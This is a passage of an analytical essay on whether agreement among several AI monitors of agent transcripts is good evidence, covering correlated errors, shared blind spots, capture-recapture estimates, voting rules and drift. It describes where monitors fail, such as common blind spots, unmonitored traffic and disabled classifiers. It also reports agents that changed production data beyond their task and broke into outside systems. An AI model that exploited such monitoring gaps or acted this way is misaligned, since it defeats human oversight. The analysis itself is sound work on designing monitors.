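Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 bad transcripts contain an attack that no monitor can recognise. On the other 950, each monitor misses 150, and these misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 200 in total, so its miss rate is 20% as before, but 5 of those 20 percentage points come from the common blind spot. If b is the size of the blind spot and m is the miss rate outside it (here 150 / 950, or 15.8%), then for k monitors

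chance that all k miss = b + (1 − b) × mᵏ

| Monitors | Bad transcripts that all of them pass, independent errors | Bad transcripts that all of them pass, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 74 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 50 |

Adding more monitors never brings the last column below 50. Three passes now lower the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 18 instead of 118. The first monitor lowers them by a factor of five, and the other two together lower them by a further factor of less than four.

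A blind spot of this size is easy to overlook because it produces a correlation of only 0.21 between any two monitors' misses, about half the average error correlation that Kohli measured among nine judges.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) looks for such shared misses in a real data pipeline. Four systems searched companies' annual reports for numerical thresholds in debt covenants, which are conditions that a borrower must meet. Other language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read a sample of the reports in full. They found a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had flagged one, and in 16 of the 220 where none had. The study estimates that about 5% of all unanimous negatives were wrong, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a threshold.

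The four systems had not simply overlooked a clause in their input in any of the 16 cases, so a fifth system with the same input and instructions might have missed the same thresholds. The readers were also language models, so the study could not detect any errors they shared with the four systems.

### Why the number of possible answers matters

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose that two independent solvers each answer 60% of questions correctly. They are both right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. If s is the chance that two wrong answers match, and a is each solver's accuracy, then

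chance that an agreed answer is right = a² / (a² + (1 − a)² × s)

With C possible answers and wrong answers spread evenly among them, s is 1 / (C − 1):

| Possible answers | How often the solvers agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 37.8% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.0% | 99.96% |

The solvers are equally accurate in every row. With 1,000 possible answers, two wrong answers almost never match, so when the solvers agree, they are almost always both right.

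Real models choose some wrong options more often than others. If the two solvers' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, as on the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, an agreed answer would be right 84% of the time, compared with 95% if the solvers picked wrong options at random on the same questions. Agreement on a question with many options can therefore be as weak a sign of correctness as agreement on one with only a few, if most models tend to pick the same wrong option.

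Agreement is weakest as evidence when monitors can only pass or flag. If two monitors are both wrong, their verdicts always match, so s is 1 no matter how different their reasons are. The same is true in Gorbett and colleagues' tests with true-or-false claims.

Operators can ask each monitor that flags a violation which step broke which rule. This gives the monitors more possible answers, so they are less likely to agree by chance. If two monitors independently pick the same step out of several hundred, coincidence is unlikely, though a misleading step could still fool both. Operators can't compare passes this way, because a monitor that finds no violation has no step or rule to name.

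### Agreement between different models

The best recent evidence for agreement comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency chose the most common answer. A single-model verifier scored each solution from 0 to 10 and chose the highest-scoring one. Cross-model consensus had three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, then chose the solution whose final answer had the most support among those three models.

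On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, cross-model consensus chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for self-consistency and 30.0% for the single-model verifier. No method could have exceeded 56.7%, because none of the 12 solutions to each of the other problems was correct. On MATH-500, the advantage over self-consistency was smaller, with scores of 96.6% and 95.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 35.9% and 33.3%, a difference that chance could explain.

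Liu also tested four trained verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. They scored between 92.8% and 95.6% on MATH-500 and between 26.8% and 32.3% on GPQA. Cross-model consensus did better on both, but its leads over the best trained verifier could be due to chance. GPQA was also a harsh test for the verifiers because they were trained to check mathematics.

The evidence that diversity produced these gains is weaker. Liu compared panels with the same average accuracy. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, panels of different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

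Agreement also helped predict whether computer programs were correct, although programs have no single answer to compare. Liu ran programs written by four models on the same inputs, an average of 24.5 per task, and counted the programs as agreeing if all their outputs matched. The chosen program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time when all four agreed, compared with 52.9% when they did not. Two faulty programs are unlikely to produce the same long list of outputs unless they contain a similar mistake.

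### How often does a whole panel share a wrong answer?

Liu calls the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. For M models, the formula is

floor = sᴹ × ∏ⱼ [((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)], for j from 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy and ρ is their average error correlation. The formula assumes that each problem has one especially attractive wrong answer, and s is the chance that a model chooses it when wrong. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they then all choose the attractive answer. To calculate the product, Liu assumes that problem difficulty follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

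For monitors that pass or flag, s is 1. If three monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, k is 3 and the formula gives

0.6/3 × 1.6/4 × 2.6/5 = 0.042

The formula therefore predicts that about 42 of 1,000 bad transcripts would get past all three monitors. Panels A and B had the same miss rate and correlation, but no bad transcripts got past all three monitors in Panel A, while 80 did in Panel B. The formula's estimate falls between these because of the curve it assumes.

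This floor falls as the panel grows. It is 0.4% for ten such monitors and approaches zero for larger panels, because the beta distribution includes no problems that every possible model gets wrong. If the monitors shared a permanent blind spot, as in the table above, the formula would be too optimistic for large panels. Chen's statistical model had the same weakness with large groups of language models.

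For four models, Liu measured a floor of 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. The formula above overestimated the MMLU-Pro floor at 41% because it assumes that wrong models favour one attractive option, when on this test they spread over several. A version that allows for this predicted 15.5%. Both versions need an answer key for a sample of problems to measure accuracy, correlation and the popularity of wrong answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough.

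The 3.0% on GPQA was six of 198 questions. In two, the models were right but worded the answer differently from the key. In the other four, they shared a convention or assumption. On one chemistry question, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram. Correcting the two grading errors lowers the floor to 2.0%.

### Agreement of a model with itself

Ding's main study, based on 265,000 answers from OpenAI models, was much less encouraging. It measured a model's agreement with itself over 50 answers to each question. The GPQA questions had four options.

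GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement with itself on 77% of its GPQA entries. This strong agreement raised the chance of a correct answer only from 48% across all entries to 52%. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, agreed with itself less often, but its agreement was more informative. Strong agreement raised its chance of a correct answer from 52% to 64%.

Some of this agreement depended on the position of an option rather than its content. Ding tested 48 questions with their options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Repeating a question 50 times with the options in one order cannot reveal this effect of position.

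Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find the sources of wrong agreement. They used other runs of the same question to estimate how strongly a model preferred each wrong answer, then simulated independent answers with those preferences. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it reproduced 59% to 78%.

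Most wrong agreement on GPQA therefore looks like repeated rolls of the same loaded die. More rolls measure the bias more precisely, but they do not show whether the favoured answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

Ding also made an exploratory comparison between providers, separate from the 265,000 answers. Three Claude models answered 48 GPQA questions ten times each, without control over how randomly they sampled. GPT-4.1 had answered 46 of the same questions, and its most common answer matched each Claude model's on 48% to 63% of them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences for particular letters. The count was 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, also with about 5 expected, and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, which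 was not significantly more than expected.

By these counts, roughly 20% to 45% of the answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were wrong. So few questions give only weak evidence about the exact rate, but they show that agreement between models from two providers does not guarantee a correct answer. Ding adds that some GPQA questions may have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are.

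### Why the two studies differ

Liu's 3.0% floor is unanimous errors as a share of all questions, whereas Ding's 48% is errors as a share of the questions on which the model agreed with itself. Liu's panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 GPQA questions and wrong on six of those, so its error rate when unanimous was 23%.

A likelihood ratio puts the studies on the same scale. On GPQA, Liu's panel had the right majority answer on 73 questions and was unanimous on 20 of them (27.4%). It had the wrong one on 125 and was unanimous on 6 (4.8%). Unanimity was therefore 5.7 times as common when the majority answer was right. The same calculation gives these results:

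| | Right on all questions | Right when they agreed | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, four models unanimous, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 9.7 |
| Liu, four models unanimous, GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| Liu, four models unanimous, MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 mini at least 80% agreed, GPQA | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 at least 80% agreed, GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

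When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, their answers were 90.9% accurate. Their ratio was about 3.9, which is within Liu's range. Agreement among different models was useful evidence in all of these tests, but never overwhelming. A ratio of 5.7 raises the probability that a verdict is correct from 50% to 85%.

The studies differ partly because a model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than another model's. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

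The answer format probably matters too. Liu describes grading GPQA by option letter, but the errors it discusses are written-out answers, which suggests that the models had no options to choose from. If so, coincidental agreement was less likely than in Ding's four-option version. Ding's results also suggest that format matters. In all six comparisons, agreement tracked correctness more closely on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

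Differences in models and thresholds may also explain some of the gap. Self-agreement can be the stronger signal. In Liu's comparison at equal accuracy on AIME 2024, a panel of different models chose better answers, but one model's agreement with itself better separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong.

Liu also addresses an easier question, whether agreement chooses better answers than the alternatives do. A method can choose better answers than the alternatives and still be wrong on a quarter of its unanimous ones. An operator deciding whether to leave a transcript unread needs the error rate among unanimous verdicts. The operator's case also has only two possible verdicts, which makes it closer to the lower rows of the table.

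### Can witnesses of doubtful reliability confirm each other?

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with human witnesses. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, concludes that coherence points towards truth only in a very weak sense and under further conditions. A good novel, for example, is coherent without being true. Olsson describes three dubious witnesses to a robbery: one puts John at the scene, another says he has a gun, and the third says he paid a large sum into his bank account shortly afterwards. We tend to believe them because their stories fit together so well.

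The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a common compromise in which agreement cannot make claims credible from scratch but can strengthen claims that already have some credibility. Likelihood ratios support this for independent witnesses. If each report is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, every ratio is 1, so their product is also 1 and the agreement does not raise confidence in the claim.

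Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each is as likely to lie as to tell the truth. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects in which several such witnesses all name Smith. If liars pick one of the nine innocent suspects at random, a witness names Smith with a probability of 1/2 when he is guilty and 1/18 when he is not, a likelihood ratio of 9. If all ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty at first, one witness raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 50%, two raise it to 90% and three to 98.8%.

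Suppose there are two suspects and each witness tells the truth half the time. A lying witness has to name the innocent suspect, so a suspect is as likely to be named if innocent as if guilty. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and agreement among even a thousand such witnesses would be no evidence of guilt. Likewise, if monitors are right half the time on both good and bad transcripts, their agreement is no evidence that a verdict is correct.

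Olsson also discusses a measure of coherence that depends on how specific the shared claim is. When two witnesses say the same thing, their coherence is 1 divided by the claim's prior probability. If 1% of transcripts are bad, two monitors have a coherence of 100 when they both flag a transcript and 1.01 when they both pass it. This measure captures why a shared pass is unremarkable, though Olsson doubts that intuition can settle which measure of coherence is best.

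### Is varied evidence always better?

It seems obvious that reports from two independent instruments should count for more than two reports from the same one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that this can be false. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or gives random reports that are positive with probability a. Two positive reports from different instruments are better evidence than two from the same instrument only if

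1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

Suppose r is 0.1, a is 0.2, and the instruments test the claim directly. Two positive reports from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.4 for one positive report from each of two instruments. A random instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that this instrument is reliable.

This would be a reason to run one monitor twice instead of using a second, but it assumes that unreliable instruments report at random. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assume that an unreliable source always reports in the same direction, so a second report from it adds nothing. In the example above, the ratio for one instrument stays at 1.6 after two reports, while two instruments still give 2.4. They prove that under this assumption, sources with independent reliability are always better.

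Language models are closer to the second case, since rerunning a model tends to repeat its mistakes. This favours using different monitors over rerunning one, as long as the monitors are about equally accurate and fail for different reasons. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models simplify by treating an unreliable source's report as completely uninformative. A monitor is probably reliable on some kinds of transcript and biased on others.

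Claveau and Grenier also find that testing two different consequences of a hypothesis sometimes gives weaker evidence than testing one consequence twice, even when the sources are probably reliable. They conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

### When complete agreement is suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that additional agreement can even lower confidence. One example, a police line-up, assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, based on experiments with witnesses. It also assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is flawed, for instance because the suspect stands out. In a flawed line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, regardless of guilt.

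If a suspect is at first equally likely to be guilty or innocent, one witness's identification raises the probability of guilt to 79%, two raise it to 91% and three to 94%. The probability then falls to 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would almost never all pick the same person, even if that person were guilty, so a flawed line-up becomes the more likely explanation for their agreement. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is flawed, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

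Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him. The rule makes statistical sense in their model, though they note that the judges' discussions would have made their votes less independent than the model assumes.

Their example from cryptography leads to the same formula as the monitors' blind spot. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so k independent repetitions all accept it with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. But if there is a probability p that a memory fault makes the program accept every number, the limit becomes

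p + (1 − p) × 4⁻ᵏ

More repetitions cannot bring this below p. In this case they eventually stop helping, but they don't lower confidence, because a true prime always passes the test and a working program should therefore accept it every time.

Unanimity is therefore suspicious only when working monitors would often disagree. Three monitors that each pass 98% of good transcripts should all pass the same 94% of them, so agreement on a pass is normal. With the 5% blind spot, a unanimously passed transcript is least likely to be bad when there are four monitors. Adding more monitors raises the risk very slowly, and it returns to the original 1% only when about 150 monitors all pass the transcript. With that many monitors, about 95% of good transcripts would be falsely flagged at least once if false flags are independent.

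Unanimous flags become suspicious with far fewer monitors, because each monitor catches only 80% of bad transcripts, so ten independent monitors would all flag about 11% of them. Suppose that one good transcript in a thousand contains something harmless that triggers every monitor, such as a quoted example of an attack. The chance that a unanimously flagged transcript is bad would then peak at 84% with three monitors and fall to 52% with ten. To know when further agreement should lower confidence, the operator needs the monitors' normal error rates and the frequency of such triggers, and can't get either from the verdicts alone.

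## What does agreement show when misbehaviour is rare?

When only 1% of transcripts are bad, two monitors that agree on a flag give an operator something quite different from two monitors that agree on a pass. In the worked example, 800 of each monitor's 2,780 flags are correct, so a single flag means a 29% chance of real misbehaviour. If the monitors' errors are independent, a second flag raises that to 94%:

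| | Transcripts | Bad ones among them | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 680 | 640 | 94% |
| They differ | 4,201 | 320 | 7.6% |
| Both pass | 95,120 | 40 | 0.04% |

People can check the flags. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the 680 agreed flags takes about 113 hours, and reading the 4,201 disputed transcripts as well takes about 810 hours in total. Reading every agreed pass would take nearly 16,000 hours, or about 400 hours for each bad transcript found. Operators therefore leave most agreed passes unread and miss any mistakes among those.

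This matters when the monitors share errors. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.25 on both good and bad transcripts. They would then agree in flagging 680 bad transcripts and about 525 good ones, so an agreed flag would be right only 56% of the time. Reviewers would soon notice so many false alarms, but nobody would notice that the number of bad transcripts both monitors pass had doubled from 40 to 80.

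Checking flags also depends on the reviewers' attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands that a coding agent wanted to run. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A long run of false alarms could dull a reviewer's attention in the same way, although the testers in this study were not reviewing flags.

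Many transcripts have no flags because no monitor read them, so they don't count as agreed passes. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's monitor that sees both prompts and outputs read only 0.2% of internal tool-use traffic from outside the common coding agents. The cybersecurity incidents behind an increase in the company's misalignment risk rating all occurred in that traffic.

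### Estimating what both monitors missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of missed incidents from the flags alone. Biologists use it to count animals. They might catch and mark 60 fish, release them, and later catch another 60, of which 45 have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the first one included about three quarters of the fish in the lake, so the lake has about 80 fish. In general, for catches of n₁ and n₂ with m animals in common,

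estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Software engineers have applied the same method to inspections since the 1990s. Several reviewers separately list the defects they find in a design or a program, and the team uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defects remain. If the estimate is high, the team can inspect the work again. The simplest version assumes that reviewers find defects independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If some defects are easier to find than others, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when reviewers specialise in different kinds of defect, because their lists then overlap too little.

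With monitors, people first have to confirm the flags, since false flags would otherwise count as incidents. In the worked example, they would read the 4,881 transcripts that at least one monitor flagged and confirm 960 incidents. Each monitor found 800 of these, with 640 in common, so the estimated total is 800 × 800 / 640 = 1,000, which is the true number. If the monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.25, the overlap would be 680 and the estimated total 941. The operator would have confirmed 920 incidents and would expect about 21 more, but the monitors would have missed 80.

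A complete blind spot is worse. Suppose an agent causes 200 incidents, of which 120 are invisible to both monitors. Each monitor catches 60 of the other 80, with 45 in common:

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in total | 80 | 200 |
| Found by at least one monitor | 75 | 75 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 125 |

The operator cannot detect the problem from the overlap. Two independent monitors that each catch 75% of 80 incidents should have 45 in common, and the operator sees 45. The method has correctly counted the incidents that the monitors could find, but the count excludes any that neither could find.

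Anthropic's study with paid testers provides a known total, 1,053 dangerous commands, for checking the method. Auto mode, the company's automated monitor, blocked 937 of them, including 137 of the 143 that testers refused. From these counts, the formula gives an estimated total of 937 × 143 / 137 = 978. The testers and the monitor together caught 943, so the estimated number that got past both is 35, but the actual number was 110.

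If the testers and the monitor had erred independently, they would have caught about 127 of the same commands. Ten more shared catches were enough to cut the estimate of missed commands by two thirds. Some dangerous commands were probably easier than others for both people and the monitor to recognise. Two AI models are far more alike than a person and a model, so their catches could easily overlap more.

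Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems raises the same difficulty. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity. A capture-recapture estimate based on the first search and the later scan gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which implies that none were missed. But four incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, both searches relied on AI models, and Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it began the later scan.

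Monitors tend to share errors, so a capture-recapture estimate will usually be too low. A high estimate is therefore good reason to believe the monitors are missing a lot, but a low one is only weak evidence that they are missing little.

### How much do monitors of AI agents agree?

In Apollo Research's calibration study, 16 models scored coding transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. To measure how similar the models' errors were, Apollo subtracted each model's score from a reference score for each transcript, then correlated these differences between models. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. By Kish's formula, three monitors with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

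In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to production data that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the transcript 2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored it 5, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 7. If an operator had flagged scores of 7 or more, a panel of the three Claude models would have unanimously passed the transcript.

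Models from another provider can also add false flags. In a second transcript, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2. The same three Claude models scored it 2 or 3, but GPT-5.5 scored it 7.

Averaging scores from different providers' models worked better than running one model repeatedly, but for the strongest models the gains were small. Adding GPT-5.5 to the best single model, Opus 4.8, raised the rank correlation with the reference scores from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo selected these combinations on the same transcripts it used to evaluate them, so these gains may be overestimates.

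The reference scores also came from models, so they may contain errors. A wrong reference score shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction, which could inflate the correlations. That alone would not readily explain why the Claude and GPT families stood out and Gemini did not. Apollo also adjusted the reference process until it matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 transcripts. But Apollo chose which failures to insert and how severe to make them, so the results do not show how much monitors agree on ordinary traffic, where failures are rare.

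*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that judges can agree more when they have less information. Six models judged how well other models had planned sequences of software tool calls. They scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, such as choosing the right tools and calling them in the right order. They did this with and without a correct plan for comparison, and a program calculated reference scores from the correct plan.

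| | Without the correct plan | With the correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judges | 92.6% | 79.1% |
| Average kappa | 0.559 | 0.419 |

Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to "prompt-driven verdict compression" instead of genuine consensus. Without the correct plan, the prompt made full marks the default, so the judges' scores bunched at 1. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher, so it would not have revealed the problem.

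A judge that gives full marks by default will usually be right when most of the work is correct. On easy tasks planned by Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, agreement between the judges' scores and the program's averaged 95% without the correct plan and 93% with it. On hard tasks planned by the weakest model, agreement was 71% without the correct plan and 76% with it.

The default explains only part of the judges' errors. Changing it from 1 to 0.5 improved the match on hard tasks by 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points for the two weakest planning models but by at most one point for the other three. Without the correct plan, a panel of all six judges scored 79.5% on hard tasks, no better than the best single judge, which scored 79.8%.

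Lower agreement among judges given the correct plan does not mean that they all used it well. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program less closely when it had the correct plan, apparently because it penalised workable alternatives. On medium and hard tasks in one test, it did as well with a plan from an unrelated task as with the correct one, which suggests that it was anchoring on whatever plan it was given.

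### Should one flag be enough?

An operator with several monitors has to decide how many flags should send a transcript to a reviewer. With three independent monitors, the worked example gives these results:

| Rule | Bad transcripts missed | Good transcripts sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags it | 8 | 5,822 |
| At least two flag it | 104 | 117 |
| All three flag it | 488 | 1 |

Acting on any monitor's flag, instead of requiring a majority, catches 96 more bad transcripts but raises 5,705 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra catch. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to review, each extra catch requires about ten more hours of review. Preventing a miss will often be worth that time if the agent could leak data or damage a live system.

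Shared errors change this calculation. If no monitor can recognise 50 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, as in the earlier blind-spot example, acting on any flag catches only about 60 more than acting on a majority does. Each extra catch then takes about 16 hours. But if the monitors shared many of their false flags, acting on any flag would cause fewer extra false alarms and take less time. The best rule therefore depends on how the monitors' errors overlap on bad transcripts and, separately, on good ones.

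Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested rules of this kind with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Accepting an item only when every model approves it is the same as rejecting it on any flag. Li and Hai measured the loss from each rule as

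loss = share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items accepted

Here κ is the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a miss (accepting a bad item) to the loss from a false alarm (rejecting a good one). It is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. The values tested ranged from 0.25 to 4. If 1% of items are bad, these correspond to a loss ratio of about 25 to 400.

They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose a rule for each panel, and measured the loss on the other half:

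| How the rule was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the error rates and the penalties for errors, and the rest came from modelling the correlations. Li and Hai also prove that as the penalty for a miss rises, the best rule never becomes more lenient, however the models' errors depend on one another.

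No voting rule removed the effect of shared errors. Li and Hai assume that each verdict comes from a hidden score, and estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of open models from different families. In the simplest version of their model, even with unlimited judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. If errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by all but one judge.

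The method requires labelled examples of both good and bad items, and between 44% and 50% of the items in its tests were bad. An operator whose agent rarely misbehaves would struggle to collect enough real incidents to estimate how often the monitors miss the same ones.

In production, the cost of false alarms can favour a stricter standard for flagging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the monitor from the study with paid testers. It blocks an agent's action only if both a quick check and a slower one flag it:

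| | Quick check alone | Both checks must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly flagged (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At these rates for real actions, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the quick check's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the flags on which both checks agreed. Requiring agreement makes the flags far more useful but misses more of the dangerous actions. Both checks use the same model and see the same information, so the second is not independent of the first. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

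When monitors work in different ways, acting on a flag from any one of them can be especially useful. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three break-ins it had studied most closely. Its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, auto mode would have blocked two, and the monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed one. Acting on any flag would have caught all three, while requiring every type of monitor to flag an incident would have missed at least one. Three incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate.

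### Can a change in agreement reveal drift?

Drift is a gradual change in the agent's behaviour, in its tasks or in the monitors. Operators can track agreement over time without labels, and a sudden change is a good reason to investigate. But when misbehaviour is rare, the agreement rate responds weakly to it. For two independent monitors in the worked example,

agreement rate = 96.08% − 28.08% × base rate

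Doubling the base rate from 1% to 2% therefore lowers agreement by only 0.28 percentage points. Other changes can have almost the same effect, or the opposite one:

| Change | Agreement rate | Agreed flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.80% | 680 |
| The agent misbehaves twice as often | 95.52% | 1,319 |
| Each monitor's false-flag rate rises from 2% to 2.15% | 95.51% | 686 |
| 1,000 more bad transcripts, of a kind both monitors always pass | 95.84% | 679 |
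| One monitor stops flagging anything | 97.22% | 0 |

The number of agreed flags is more informative here than the agreement rate, because it nearly doubles when misbehaviour doubles but barely changes when false flags become slightly more common. Neither number would reveal the new kind of misbehaviour, which slightly raises the agreement rate.

A fall in flags can also mean that monitoring has failed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking biological misuse were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for traffic from outside contractors who provided human feedback. The same setting turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The traffic included about 133 million exchanges, and the absence of flags gave no information about what they contained. A later review of the stored transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse.

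In *When Can We Trust AI Coding of Student-Generated Text?*, Li, Mason and colleagues propose using falling agreement as a warning of drift. They used three language models to label the activities that nursing students described in written reflections. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. For one rare label, assessing how a patient had responded to care, alpha fell from 0.844 on the test reflections to 0.532 on new, unlabelled ones.

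Despite the drop in alpha, the models disagreed about as often on the new reflections as on the test reflections. The published figures imply one disagreement among 24 test reflections and five among 117 new ones, or about 4% both times. The models applied the label in about 10% of their verdicts on the test reflections and 3% on the new ones. As the label became rarer, the agreement expected by chance rose, so the same rate of disagreement produced a much lower alpha. A chance-corrected measure can therefore fall only because the behaviour has become less common, and the fall can be mistaken for drift in the monitors.

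Li and colleagues recognised that the models agreed the label was absent from nearly every reflection and disagreed only about a few possible cases. They suggest having people review those cases, which is a sensible use of disagreement whatever caused alpha to fall.

Steady agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. In testing, the models were least accurate on the label for interpreting information to understand a patient's situation. Their agreement on that label was slightly higher on the new reflections, with alpha rising from 0.683 to 0.756. Li and colleagues had no human labels for the new reflections, so they could not tell whether the models had become more accurate or had repeated the same mistakes more consistently.

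## What has to be added to agreement to make it good evidence?

Li and colleagues could have had people label some of the new reflections to learn whether their models were still accurate. These labels are an external check, meaning information about some items that does not come from the monitors. Operators can use several such checks, which differ in cost and in what they establish.

### Reading a random sample of agreed passes

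In the worked example, three independent monitors all pass 93,186 of the 100,000 transcripts. Suppose people read 300 of these, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If a share q of the agreed passes were bad, the chance of drawing n good ones in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 4.9%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are bad. In general,

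upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which works for samples of more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no reported complications.

One per cent of the agreed passes is about 930 transcripts. The base rate is also 1%, so 50 hours of reading would not even show that an agreed pass is safer than a transcript picked at random. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 93 transcripts, people would have to spend 500 hours reading 3,000 agreed passes.

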